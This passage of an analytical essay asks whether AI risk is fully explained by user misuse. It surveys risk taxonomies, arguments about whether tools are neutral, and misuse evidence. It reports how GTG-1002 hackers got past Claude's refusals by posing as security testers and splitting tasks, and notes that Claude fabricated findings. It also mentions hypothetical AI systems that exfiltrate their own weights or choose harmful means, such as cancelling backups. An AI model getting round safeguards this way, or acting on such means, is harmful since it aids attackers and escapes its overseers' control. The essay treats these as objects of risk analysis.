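# Is AI risk fully captured by the misuse of AI by its users?

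## What the claim says and how to test it

The misuse-only claim is that all serious risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from users who intend harm. AI systems write software, hold conversations, imitate voices and faces, and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. They could do serious harm by causing deaths or large financial losses, disrupting services people depend on, or, at the extreme, damaging humanity as a whole. Misuse is an obvious source of this risk because swindlers already use AI to clone voices, and attackers use it to break into computer networks.

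A good deal of policy depends on whether the claim is true. If it is, governments and companies can concentrate on screening users and punishing those who do harm with AI, and they need not worry much about what the same systems do for well-meaning users. If it is false, some of the danger would remain even if there were no malicious users.

### The argument behind the claim

Writers seldom lay out the whole argument, but its parts are common in public debate. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the starting point, that AI is a tool. A visiting research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, she was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a television audience that AI is an agent and not a tool. She calls that way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. EGIC, a research centre concerned with Europe and the Gulf, published an article that supplies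 more of the reasoning: AI is just a tool, it has no intent of its own, and its effects depend on how people use it. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. AI is a tool.
2. A tool does harm only through its user's intentions.
3. Therefore the danger of AI lies in its users' intentions.

The conclusion supports the misuse-only claim only if we read premise 2 narrowly, as a claim about harm that the user intends. We can also read it loosely, to mean that a tool does nothing until somebody uses it for some purpose. That is true of chainsaws, but a man who means only to prune a tree can still lose a hand. On the loose reading, even his injury came "through his intentions", because he intended to do something. The narrow reading is a substantial claim about the world and needs a defense.

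Premise 1 is also disputed. The News' *When AI decides* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Harari described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, a direct challenge to the familiar comparison of AI with a weapon.

Calling AI a tool also assumes that its user controls it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They argue that an operator who cannot control such a system cannot make it act reliably on any plan, including a plan to seize power. Deliberate misuse on that scale therefore requires a system that does more or less what its operator wants, though smaller-scale misuse such as fraud can work with a less reliable one. So anyone who attributes the whole danger of advanced AI to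 misuse has assumed that developers will succeed in making it obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a disobedient AGI and an obedient one in bad hands could each cause a catastrophe, and that many current methods of making systems obedient plausibly make misuse easier. Their case rests largely on philosophical argument about future systems and does not quantify either danger, but it does show that the claim cannot simply assume human control of AI.

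The closest published argument with numbered premises is broader than the misuse-only claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from remarks in the press and calls it the Argument from Human Frailty. Its first premise is that AI can threaten human existence only in combination with some human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. The argument concludes that there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over, since there are other good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway. Frailty here includes malice, but also recklessness, poor foresight, overconfidence in the technology and bad regulation. It therefore covers an engineer who overlooks a flaw in the training data and intends no harm.

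Popular versions are often just as broad. In Arab News' *The real danger isn't AI, it's human stupidity*, the columnist calls AI an extraordinarily powerful tool and fears that the people who hold it will refuse to become wiser. In Uniarts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, the scholar Schlienger traces the harms of AI to sloppy human thinking. But foolish or sloppy people may mean no harm. "Humans are the danger" can therefore be true even if the misuse-only claim is false, and examples of human folly don't support the claim that users intend harm. Some defenders reply that a human is always at fault somewhere, but Swoboda and colleagues think this reply would make their own version of the argument trivially true.

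### Users, operators, developers and misuse

The user is the person or group that gives an AI system its tasks. The operator is whoever runs the system and is responsible for it at the time, and the developer is the organisation that trains it. Suppose a hospital runs a scheduling assistant on a model that a software company trained. The company is the developer, the hospital is the operator, and the nurse who types in a request is the user. When a company tests its own model before release, it is both developer and operator, and its staff are usually the users.

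An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing the steps itself and acting through software tools, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Recent official definitions agree closely on this. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) specifies little or no human oversight, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) specifies relatively little human intervention during the task. This engineer's sense of "agent" is narrower than Harari's. One can accept that a program is an agent in this sense and still agree with Margaryan that it is a tool.

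The standard definition of misuse is "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", from *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). Anderljung and Hazell note that this excludes accidents and incompetent use, where the harm is not intended. A trader who lets a badly configured program lose his clients' savings has not misused AI in this sense, even if he is negligent.

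Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" is a value-laden word, which makes misuse a contentious and political concept, and they try to keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise. One of their cases is the Chinese government's use of AI in surveillance and in the persecution of the Uyghur population in Xinjiang. An official who orders such surveillance might describe it as keeping public order. It is still misuse on their definition, because the official intends the surveillance and persecution, and these are harmful whether or not he would call them that.

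*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition that restricts misuse to harm a user brings about against the developer's wishes. This excludes a developer that uses its own system to seize power, a case that Anderljung and Hazell's definition covers. Their broader definition is a fairer test of the misuse-only claim because it lets the claim cover more cases.

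### All, most or first

People who say that the real danger of AI is misuse may mean any of three things:

- **All:** every serious risk from AI is a risk of misuse.
- **Most:** misuse accounts for the larger part of the serious risk.
- **First:** misuse will do serious harm before anything else about AI does.

Of the three versions of the claim, only "all" means that misuse fully captures AI risk. The other two are easier to defend, and much of the evidence people offer for the misuse-only claim is evidence for them. The World Internet Conference, for example, places misuse and crime among the most pressing present concerns, alongside threats to reliable information and to critical systems. It adds that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the worst harm to come later, from a different cause. Swoboda and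 colleagues likewise report a view in the press that the most pressing risks will more probably come from "accidental or malicious misuse" than from a power-hungry superintelligence. That comparison allows for both dangers, and "accidental misuse" includes cases that Anderljung and Hazell's definition excludes.

The three readings also need different kinds of evidence. Testing "first" requires knowing when each kind of harm appears. Testing "most" requires counting or estimating the harms and deciding how to weigh a rare disaster against a common crime. "All" is a universal claim, so one well-founded class of exceptions is enough to refute it. Defenders of the claim can reasonably ask, though, that an exception be likely enough and bad enough to count as a serious risk.

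### The good-intentions test

A simple thought experiment separates "all" from the weaker readings. Suppose that no user of AI intends harm, and ask how much of the risk remains. In terms of probability, fix a period, say the next ten years, and let "harm" stand for a serious disaster involving AI in that period. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm and a user intends it) + P(harm and no user intends it)

The equation holds whatever one believes about AI, because in any disaster either some user intended the harm or no user did. The two terms on the right are the intended risk and the unintended risk. The misuse-only claim implies that the unintended risk is negligible. The weaker claim that misuse is most of the problem implies only that the intended risk is the larger of the two. The claim that misuse comes "first" is about timing and implies nothing about the size of either risk.

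Misuse could account for most AI risk without accounting for all of it. In a hypothetical set of ten AI disasters, eight have a malicious user behind them. A government that screened users perfectly would prevent those eight. That policy would be very successful, and anyone who had said beforehand that most of the danger was misuse would have been right. But the other two disasters would still happen, so it would be false that all of the danger was misuse.

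Counting disasters can also mislead. If each of the eight malicious disasters kills 100 people and each of the other two kills 1,000, misuse accounts for 80% of the disasters but only 800 of the 2,800 deaths. Even the claim that misuse is "most" of the risk then fails if one counts deaths, so anyone who defends it has to say what they are measuring.

In practice the two kinds of risk may affect each other, although in the example removing the malicious users leaves the other two disasters unchanged. A developer that didn't have to guard against criminals might spend the money it saved on testing, which would lower the unintended risk, or it might give its systems more freedom, which would raise it. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right about methods of making systems obedient, a developer that uses those methods may lower the unintended risk while raising the intended risk. The unintended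 risk in the equation therefore only approximates the risk that would remain if all users meant well, but the approximation is good enough to test a claim that almost no risk would remain.

Some disasters would have more than one cause. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's computers. The person intends harm, but the system started the scheme. If he gives the system any of its tasks, he is a user, and the equation puts the case under intended risk. This sorting favours the misuse-only claim because it counts every mixed case as misuse, so whatever still falls under unintended risk is harder to attribute to misuse.

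### How researchers classify the risks

Researchers who list AI risks have for some years treated malicious use as one category among several. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) gives four proximate causes of catastrophic risk: malicious use (intentional), a race between companies or armed forces (environmental), poor safety inside organisations (accidental), and AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them (internal). It also allows for one cause leading to another. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, its system might leak, and a terrorist might get hold of it. The equation above counts the resulting attack as intended risk, although the race helped to cause it.

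Shah and colleagues come closest to the good-intentions test, because they sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though they use "knowingly" very broadly. More generally, a system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. Shah and colleagues' third area is mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The fourth is structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI. This risk would remain if any one person acted differently. They warn that real cases will often mix these areas.

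Bengio and colleagues published the broadest current assessment in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions, in which systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, range from unreliable answers to a loss of human control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own choices, come from the wide use of AI across society. Neither malfunctions nor systemic risks require a user who means harm.

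The borders between these categories are loose, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Manipulation is listed under malicious use, and criminals do use AI to manipulate their victims, but the same chapter describes companion apps that foster psychological dependence because their developers optimised them to hold users' attention. The newest scheme, from the World Internet Conference, is even harder to sort by intention. Only one of its five areas, misuse and crime, refers to intentional harm by name. The other four are information integrity, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophic risk, and each can include both deliberate and unintended harm. The scheme also leaves out military uses of AI, where harming an enemy is often the purpose.

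A classification of AI risks cannot by itself refute the misuse-only claim. Bengio and colleagues caution that they may include a risk that is neither likely nor severe, so a defender of the claim could accept all three of their categories but argue that two contain only trivial dangers. Refuting the claim would take evidence that AI systems do, or could do, more than trivial harm when every user means well.

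## Whether AI is a tool in the way a weapon is

People who believe that all AI risk comes from misuse often compare AI to a weapon. A gun does nothing until somebody picks it up, and what happens next seems to depend on that person. The comparison relies on an older idea in the philosophy of technology, that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad. Philosophers have debated this idea for decades, mostly using guns, bridges and machines as examples.

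### The case for neutrality

Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, applied the idea to AI in a 2026 column for Arab News. He writes that technology is socially, morally and ethically neutral, and that the people who invent, introduce and especially regulate it will determine whether it does good or harm. Like other popular versions of the idea, this is broader than the claim that all AI risk comes from misuse by users, since it also covers careless inventors and weak regulators. Mekelberg also worries that AI could bypass human judgment altogether, which is hard to reconcile with his view that technology is neutral.

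The philosopher Joseph Pitt has made the most thorough defence of the view that technology is value-neutral, under the slogan that guns don't kill, people kill. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument from two premises: if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining it, and we cannot find them. Pitt concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

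To support the second premise, Pitt imagines a blueprint of a highway overpass and asks the reader to point to the value in it. The reader could point to the number for the clearance above the road, but nothing in the drawing marks that number as a human value and the number for the roadbed's depth as a mere measurement. Pitt also observes that the same object means different things to different people. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may stand for prestige to the university's president and for a professional career to a player, which makes it unclear whose values it would contain. Both points rest on his view that a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act. On this view, an overpass or a stadium cannot contain values because it cannot endorse anything.

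Pitt's view fits a hammer well, since the same hammer can build a cot or break a shop window. It fits a handgun fairly well, because a police officer and a robber may carry the same model. It even seems to fit an AI agent that writes fundraising letters for a charity in the morning and for a swindler in the afternoon.

Miller rejects the argument. He thinks a value need not move anyone to act. On his test, a physical feature of an object embodies a value if some value-laden function requires the feature and nothing else reasonably justifies it. For example, some city benches are divided into single seats by high bars, which stop homeless people from lying down. A plain hammer embodies very little by this test, but AI agents embody a good deal, because developers train them to refuse certain requests, and that training is hard to explain without mentioning what the developers approve and disapprove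 of.

Whether Pitt is right hardly matters for the misuse-only claim, though. Even if no artefact contains any values, artefacts can still do harm that nobody intends, as when a loose roof tile falls and kills a pedestrian. Pitt's argument is about where values lie, and it does not support the premise that a tool does harm only when its user means it to.

### Harm that comes with the design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that a design can favour some people over others before anyone decides how to use it. His best-known example is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, New York. On his account, the planner Robert Moses specified them too low for twelve-foot buses, so poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, found it hard to reach Moses's public park at Jones Beach. Historians have since disputed the story, as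 Miller notes. If it is true, the exclusion was intended by Moses, the designer, and not by the users of the overpasses, who were motorists on their way to the beach.

Winner's other main example involves no ill will. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass through the field. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that agricultural research at public universities had for decades favoured big agricultural businesses, so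 a successful invention was likely to help them and hurt others.

The mechanism doesn't need a malicious inventor, grower or machine operator, and it isn't limited to small harms. This holds even if, as a defender of the misuse-only claim can fairly say, the farm jobs lost in the tomato case were a downside of progress and fell well short of a disaster.

Winner also considers the stronger thesis that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, or are at least strongly compatible with one. An atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command whatever the country's politics, because anything looser would be too dangerous. Advocates of solar power say it suits local control but doesn't require it.

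This doesn't add much to our understanding of a hammer, which is cheap and gives its owner little power over anyone, but handguns are different. *On Guns and other Devices*, a short essay on the philosophy of technology, observes that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them, even for people who never fire one. AI agents fit the weaker version of Winner's thesis because they favour concentrated control but don't strictly require it. Training a leading system is so expensive that few companies can do it, and their decisions about its behaviour reach all their customers at once. However, some developers publish their models for anyone to run.

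### What a gun does to its holder

If a tool can change what its user wants, it is less clear that the danger starts with the user's intentions. The French philosopher Bruno Latour argued in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) that guns can change what their users want. According to one slogan, guns kill people, because having a gun makes a law-abiding citizen dangerous. The National Rifle Association, the American gun-owners' lobby, replies that people kill people, because a person is already a good citizen or a criminal and the gun only makes the killing quicker. Latour thinks both sides mistakenly treat the person and the gun as if each had a fixed character before the two came together.

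Latour then imagines an angry man who wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so he turns to a gun. Three things can happen. The man may use the gun merely as an instrument for what he already meant to do. What the gun makes possible may largely determine what he does. Or he may form a new aim, which Latour thinks happens more often. For example, he wanted only to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour concludes that we should attribute the killing to the man and the gun together.

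Latour offers this as an illustration, without data on how often people's aims change in this way. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has a related theory, that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller objects that people's experience of guns varies a great deal. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered an intoxicating sense of power and knew that he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. Latour can account for both experiences because he says a gun's effect depends on the holder's other connections, but this also makes his theory hard to test.

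Even if Latour is right, the man who shoots to kill intends to kill, so his act is misuse. But screening users for bad intentions, the policy that usually goes with the misuse-only claim, would be less effective. A dealer who screened customers for murderous intentions would have sold this man a gun, because he had no such intention when he bought it.

An AI agent could easily change its user's aims in this way, though a hammer seldom does. Suppose a small firm plans to write to its hundred regular customers, then discovers that its agent can write to a million strangers for almost nothing. The firm may well do that instead. Latour also says that using a tool breaks a goal into smaller tasks, and that the original goal can get lost among them. A person using a gun works out those tasks in their own head, but an AI agent does much of this itself, so the goal can get lost without the user noticing.

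### Weapons that do harm without ill will

Taking the weapon analogy literally means asking how well the misuse-only claim describes actual weapons. In 2024, the latest year with complete official figures for the United States, 15,364 people died in gun homicides and 450 in gun accidents, or about 34 homicides for every accidental death. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S*, which uses data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

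These numbers support the claim that misuse is most, but not all, of the danger guns pose to other people. The 450 deaths a year that required no malicious owner would count as a serious problem with almost any other household object. Gun suicides are also more common than gun homicides. Pew Research Center reports 27,593 gun suicides in the same year, 62% of all gun deaths. Suicide is deliberate, so one can count it as misuse, but keeping guns away from people who want to hurt others would do little to prevent it.

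With nuclear weapons, the balance between deliberate and accidental harm is harder to judge from the record. No country has used one in war since 1945, so the danger since then has consisted of near misses, some of them accidental. On the night of 23–24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. Three of its eight crew members died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, more than 200 times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. As the aircraft came apart, one of the bombs went through most of its arming steps and fell by parachute, much as it would have over a target, but it did not explode. Officials maintained that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. But Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety work at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, concluded in a 1969 review that a single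 low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

The crew were flying an ordinary patrol to deter an attack and had not misused anything. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear arsenal's record of accidents and false alarms and concluded that organisations running such complicated systems cannot rule out serious accidents, however much they care about safety. With slightly worse luck, one accident like Goldsboro could have killed more people than many years of gun homicides. The ratio of 34 to 1 for handguns is therefore a poor guide to more powerful weapons.

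Weapons also create danger by frightening people they are not meant to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Suppose two neighbouring countries want peace, but neither can be sure of the other's motives. The first buys missiles to deter an attack. The second cannot tell whether those missiles are for defence, so it buys its own. The first takes this as evidence of hostility and buys more. Both are now poorer and less safe than before, and in a crisis each may have a reason to strike first. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

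Not every war fits this pattern. Germany's neighbours in the 1930s did not misunderstand a peaceful government, and arming sooner might have made them safer. But wars that do fit the pattern are a problem for the claim that misuse accounts for all the risk. Soldiers in such a war fire on purpose, so the equation in the previous section counts their victims under intended risk. Yet neither government wanted the war, and there was no aggressor to screen out beforehand. The intention to kill formed late, partly because the two sides had armed.

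### Where an AI agent differs from a weapon

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) examine three ways AI might threaten human survival: people might lose control of a powerful system, an arms race might destabilise the world, or someone might turn AI into a weapon. They think the second and third have much in common with the familiar dangers of nuclear weapons, but that the loss of control is new to AI. A bomb can go off by accident, but it cannot look for another way to reach its target when the first one fails.

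Even in ordinary work, an AI agent can choose how to pursue its user's goal. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce what her company pays for data storage. The agent can delete old files, compress them, move them to a cheaper supplier or cancel a backup service that nobody has used for a year. If it cancels the backups a week before a fire, the company loses its records. The manager had good intentions when she set the goal, but the agent chose the means, and she may never have thought about the backups. A person firing a handgun, by contrast, decides where to point it and when to shoot.

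The difference between weapons and AI agents is partly one of degree. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after it was laid, and a guided missile corrects its own course. Mekelberg asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon, one that selects its own targets, made a lethal mistake, and lists the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer among the candidates. These weapons fit the misuse-only claim less well than a handgun does because, as with AI agents, more happens between the user's decision and the harm. But a landmine explodes according to one crude rule that its designer chose, whereas an agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps that neither its user nor its developer considered in advance.

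AI also differs from most weapons in how people make it. An engineer who designs a pistol specifies every part and can explain what each one does. AI developers set up a very large network of adjustable numbers and run a training process that repeatedly alters those numbers until the system's answers and actions score well on examples and tests. Developers choose the examples and the scoring but don't write the behaviour itself, and it can still surprise them. AI agents sometimes depart from their instructions.

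This makes it harder to find out what went wrong after a failure and to rule out another one. After Goldsboro, Jones could go through the bomb's safety devices and identify the switch that had held. The developer of an AI model can read every number in it and still not know which ones made it cancel the backups. Pitt asked his readers to find the value in a blueprint, but a trained system has no blueprint of its behaviour. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a model, but developers mostly learn what a system will do by trying it out, and they cannot try every situation it will meet.

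### Tool AI and agent AI

If the trouble comes from letting a system act, one solution is to build systems that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished tool AI from agent AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some objective, but a tool AI only shows the result to a person, with an explanation and some alternatives, while an agent AI carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that researchers might build even very powerful AI as a tool, and that it would be much safer than an agent.

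His distinction explains why the tool comparison seemed natural for earlier AI and is less natural now. But misuse does not account for all the risk even from AI that only gives advice, because advice can cause harm that no one intended. A driver might follow a suggested route onto a flooded road, though neither he nor the people who made the map meant any harm. He could have looked at the road and turned back, but an agent that acts for him may remove that chance.

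The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would not stay tools for long. He argued that a person who has to read and approve every suggestion is slow and expensive, so in a business such as share trading, a firm that waits for human approval will lose to one that lets its program trade. He also argued that a system that can act will learn things a passive adviser would miss, because it can choose which information to look for, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort. If he is right, people who start with a tool will have good reasons to let it act.

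The obvious reply is that economic pressure works through human decisions, and people can, and sometimes do, decline to delegate to AI when the stakes are high enough. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies can require a person to approve payments, and users can withhold passwords from an AI agent.

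In ordinary business, though, people have readily delegated work to AI. *The state of AI in 2025*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed almost 2,000 people about their organisations in the summer of 2025. It found that 23% said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent in at least one part of its work, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with agents. No more than 10% reported scaling up agents in any single business function, such as marketing or finance. Adoption has grown since then, and by 2026 the large AI companies all sold agents that write and run software. The same model can often either answer questions in a chat window or carry out commands on a computer, depending on the permissions the user gives it, so a user can sometimes turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by changing a setting.

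The survey does not show how many of these organisations felt forced to adopt agents, and a firm that wants to refuse still can. So Branwen's argument holds up as a prediction that most people will use agents when doing so saves them time, though the reply is right that they are free not to. Neither point does much to support the claim that all AI risk comes from misuse. A manager who hands a task to an agent has made a choice and may be responsible for what follows, but she intended to get the work done more cheaply.

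## Misuse: harm that people intend

Even if AI is not a tool in the way a weapon is, misuse could still be its main danger. The case for thinking so starts from what AI does for people who already want to cause harm. It can increase how much one person can do, how many people can do it and how much damage each attack causes. These increases multiply one another:

expected harm per year = number of people able × share of them willing × successful attacks by each × damage per attack

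Suppose 10,000 people have the skills to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, and one in 1,000 of them is willing to do it. If each of those ten attackers succeeds twice a year and does $1 million of damage each time, together they do $20 million of damage a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of people with these skills to 100,000 and doubles the number of successful attacks each attacker can carry out. The damage rises to $400 million a year, even though the same share of skilled people are willing to attack and each attack does the same damage as before.

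AI might also raise the share of people with a dangerous skill who are willing to use it for harm. Learning such a skill without AI usually takes years among teachers and colleagues, who may notice that something is wrong, and leaves the learner with a career to lose. Someone who gets the skill from an AI system in an afternoon has no such colleagues and may not have a career at stake.

Defenders can also use AI, which lowers the number of successful attacks. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair it as well as attack it. If flawless code is possible, a defender who worked hard enough could eventually become invulnerable, but a hospital with old software and a small, overworked technical staff is far from that point.

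The argument is also attractive because malicious people already have harmful goals, so nobody has to explain how an AI system might acquire one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, finds eight speakers who argue that because AI is a tool, any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. Many of their opponents also worry about malicious people, and part of the disagreement is over whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or makes it worse.

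### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

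Human operators chose the targets. The AI then did about 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, which no human team could match. The operators stepped in at a few important points, such as approving a break-in or deciding which stolen data to keep. In one example from Anthropic, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

If people supplied between a tenth and a fifth of the effort, each hour of human work supported five to ten hours of work in total. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that all of the AI's work was useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

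GTG-1002 wrote little advanced software of its own. It relied mostly on freely available security programs and used Claude to coordinate them. Anthropic therefore expects that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale.

Although the AI worked with so little supervision, the campaign was plainly misuse, since the operators set out to steal secrets and the AI helped them do it. The misuse was harder to recognise while it was happening. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the hackers said they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and they divided the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

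Outsiders cannot check most of this account. Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, and it gains from a reputation for catching attackers. But a company has little reason to invent a story in which spies use its product to break into government agencies.

### Skilled attackers and unskilled ones

GTG-1002 was a professional, well-funded group, so its campaign shows how much AI can help people who are already capable. Ordinary crime provides evidence that AI also makes more people capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

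Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in orchestration, meaning how well they get AI to carry out the many parts of an attack together, rather than in technical skill.

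Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a summary of the report by CyberScoop, a computer security news site, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software.

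State hackers still have other advantages over lone criminals, because a government can pay hundreds of people for years and protect them from prosecution. But if Anthropic is right about skill, the number of people who can carry out a serious attack has grown, and that number is the first term in the equation above.

The reports contain much less information about the damage. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had identified, not as typical misuse. The cases show what some attackers can now do, but not how common such attacks are or how many of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. AI adds less to the total harm when it helps a criminal who could have bought ransomware elsewhere than when it helps one who could not otherwise have attacked at all.

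### Help for beginners in the laboratory

The worst misuse of AI might be biological, because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. But making one takes physical laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do for its user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with that work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but could not use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

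Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in the biology. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three-quarters of the time.

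AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without it, though the gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

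Some of the difficulty arose because the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach it better than reading instructions.

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

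The models are also out of date, because developers have released much more capable ones since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. Anderljung and Hazell note that governments can restrict materials as well as information. Much of the international control of chemical weapons already works this way.

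A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner does, because experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues give this as one explanation for why models do well on tests written by experts but helped these novices so little. If so, the more urgent worry is a skilled person with bad intentions. In September 2026, according to WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and had strengthened the restrictions on such research in its latest models. These precautions show that the company takes the danger seriously, but not how much the models would have helped.

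The evidence that AI makes misuse more dangerous is much stronger for computer crime than for biology. A hacker can let an AI agent do most of the work, but a would-be bioterrorist still has to do a good deal by hand.

### The "rogue human" argument

A different argument for putting misuse first doesn't depend on today's evidence. In May 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with help from AI is far more likely to do it, and much earlier. They state this conclusion without setting out every step, but the reasoning seems to be:

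1. Any harm that an AI system could do on its own, a person could do with help from a less capable system.
2. Developers will build the less capable systems first.
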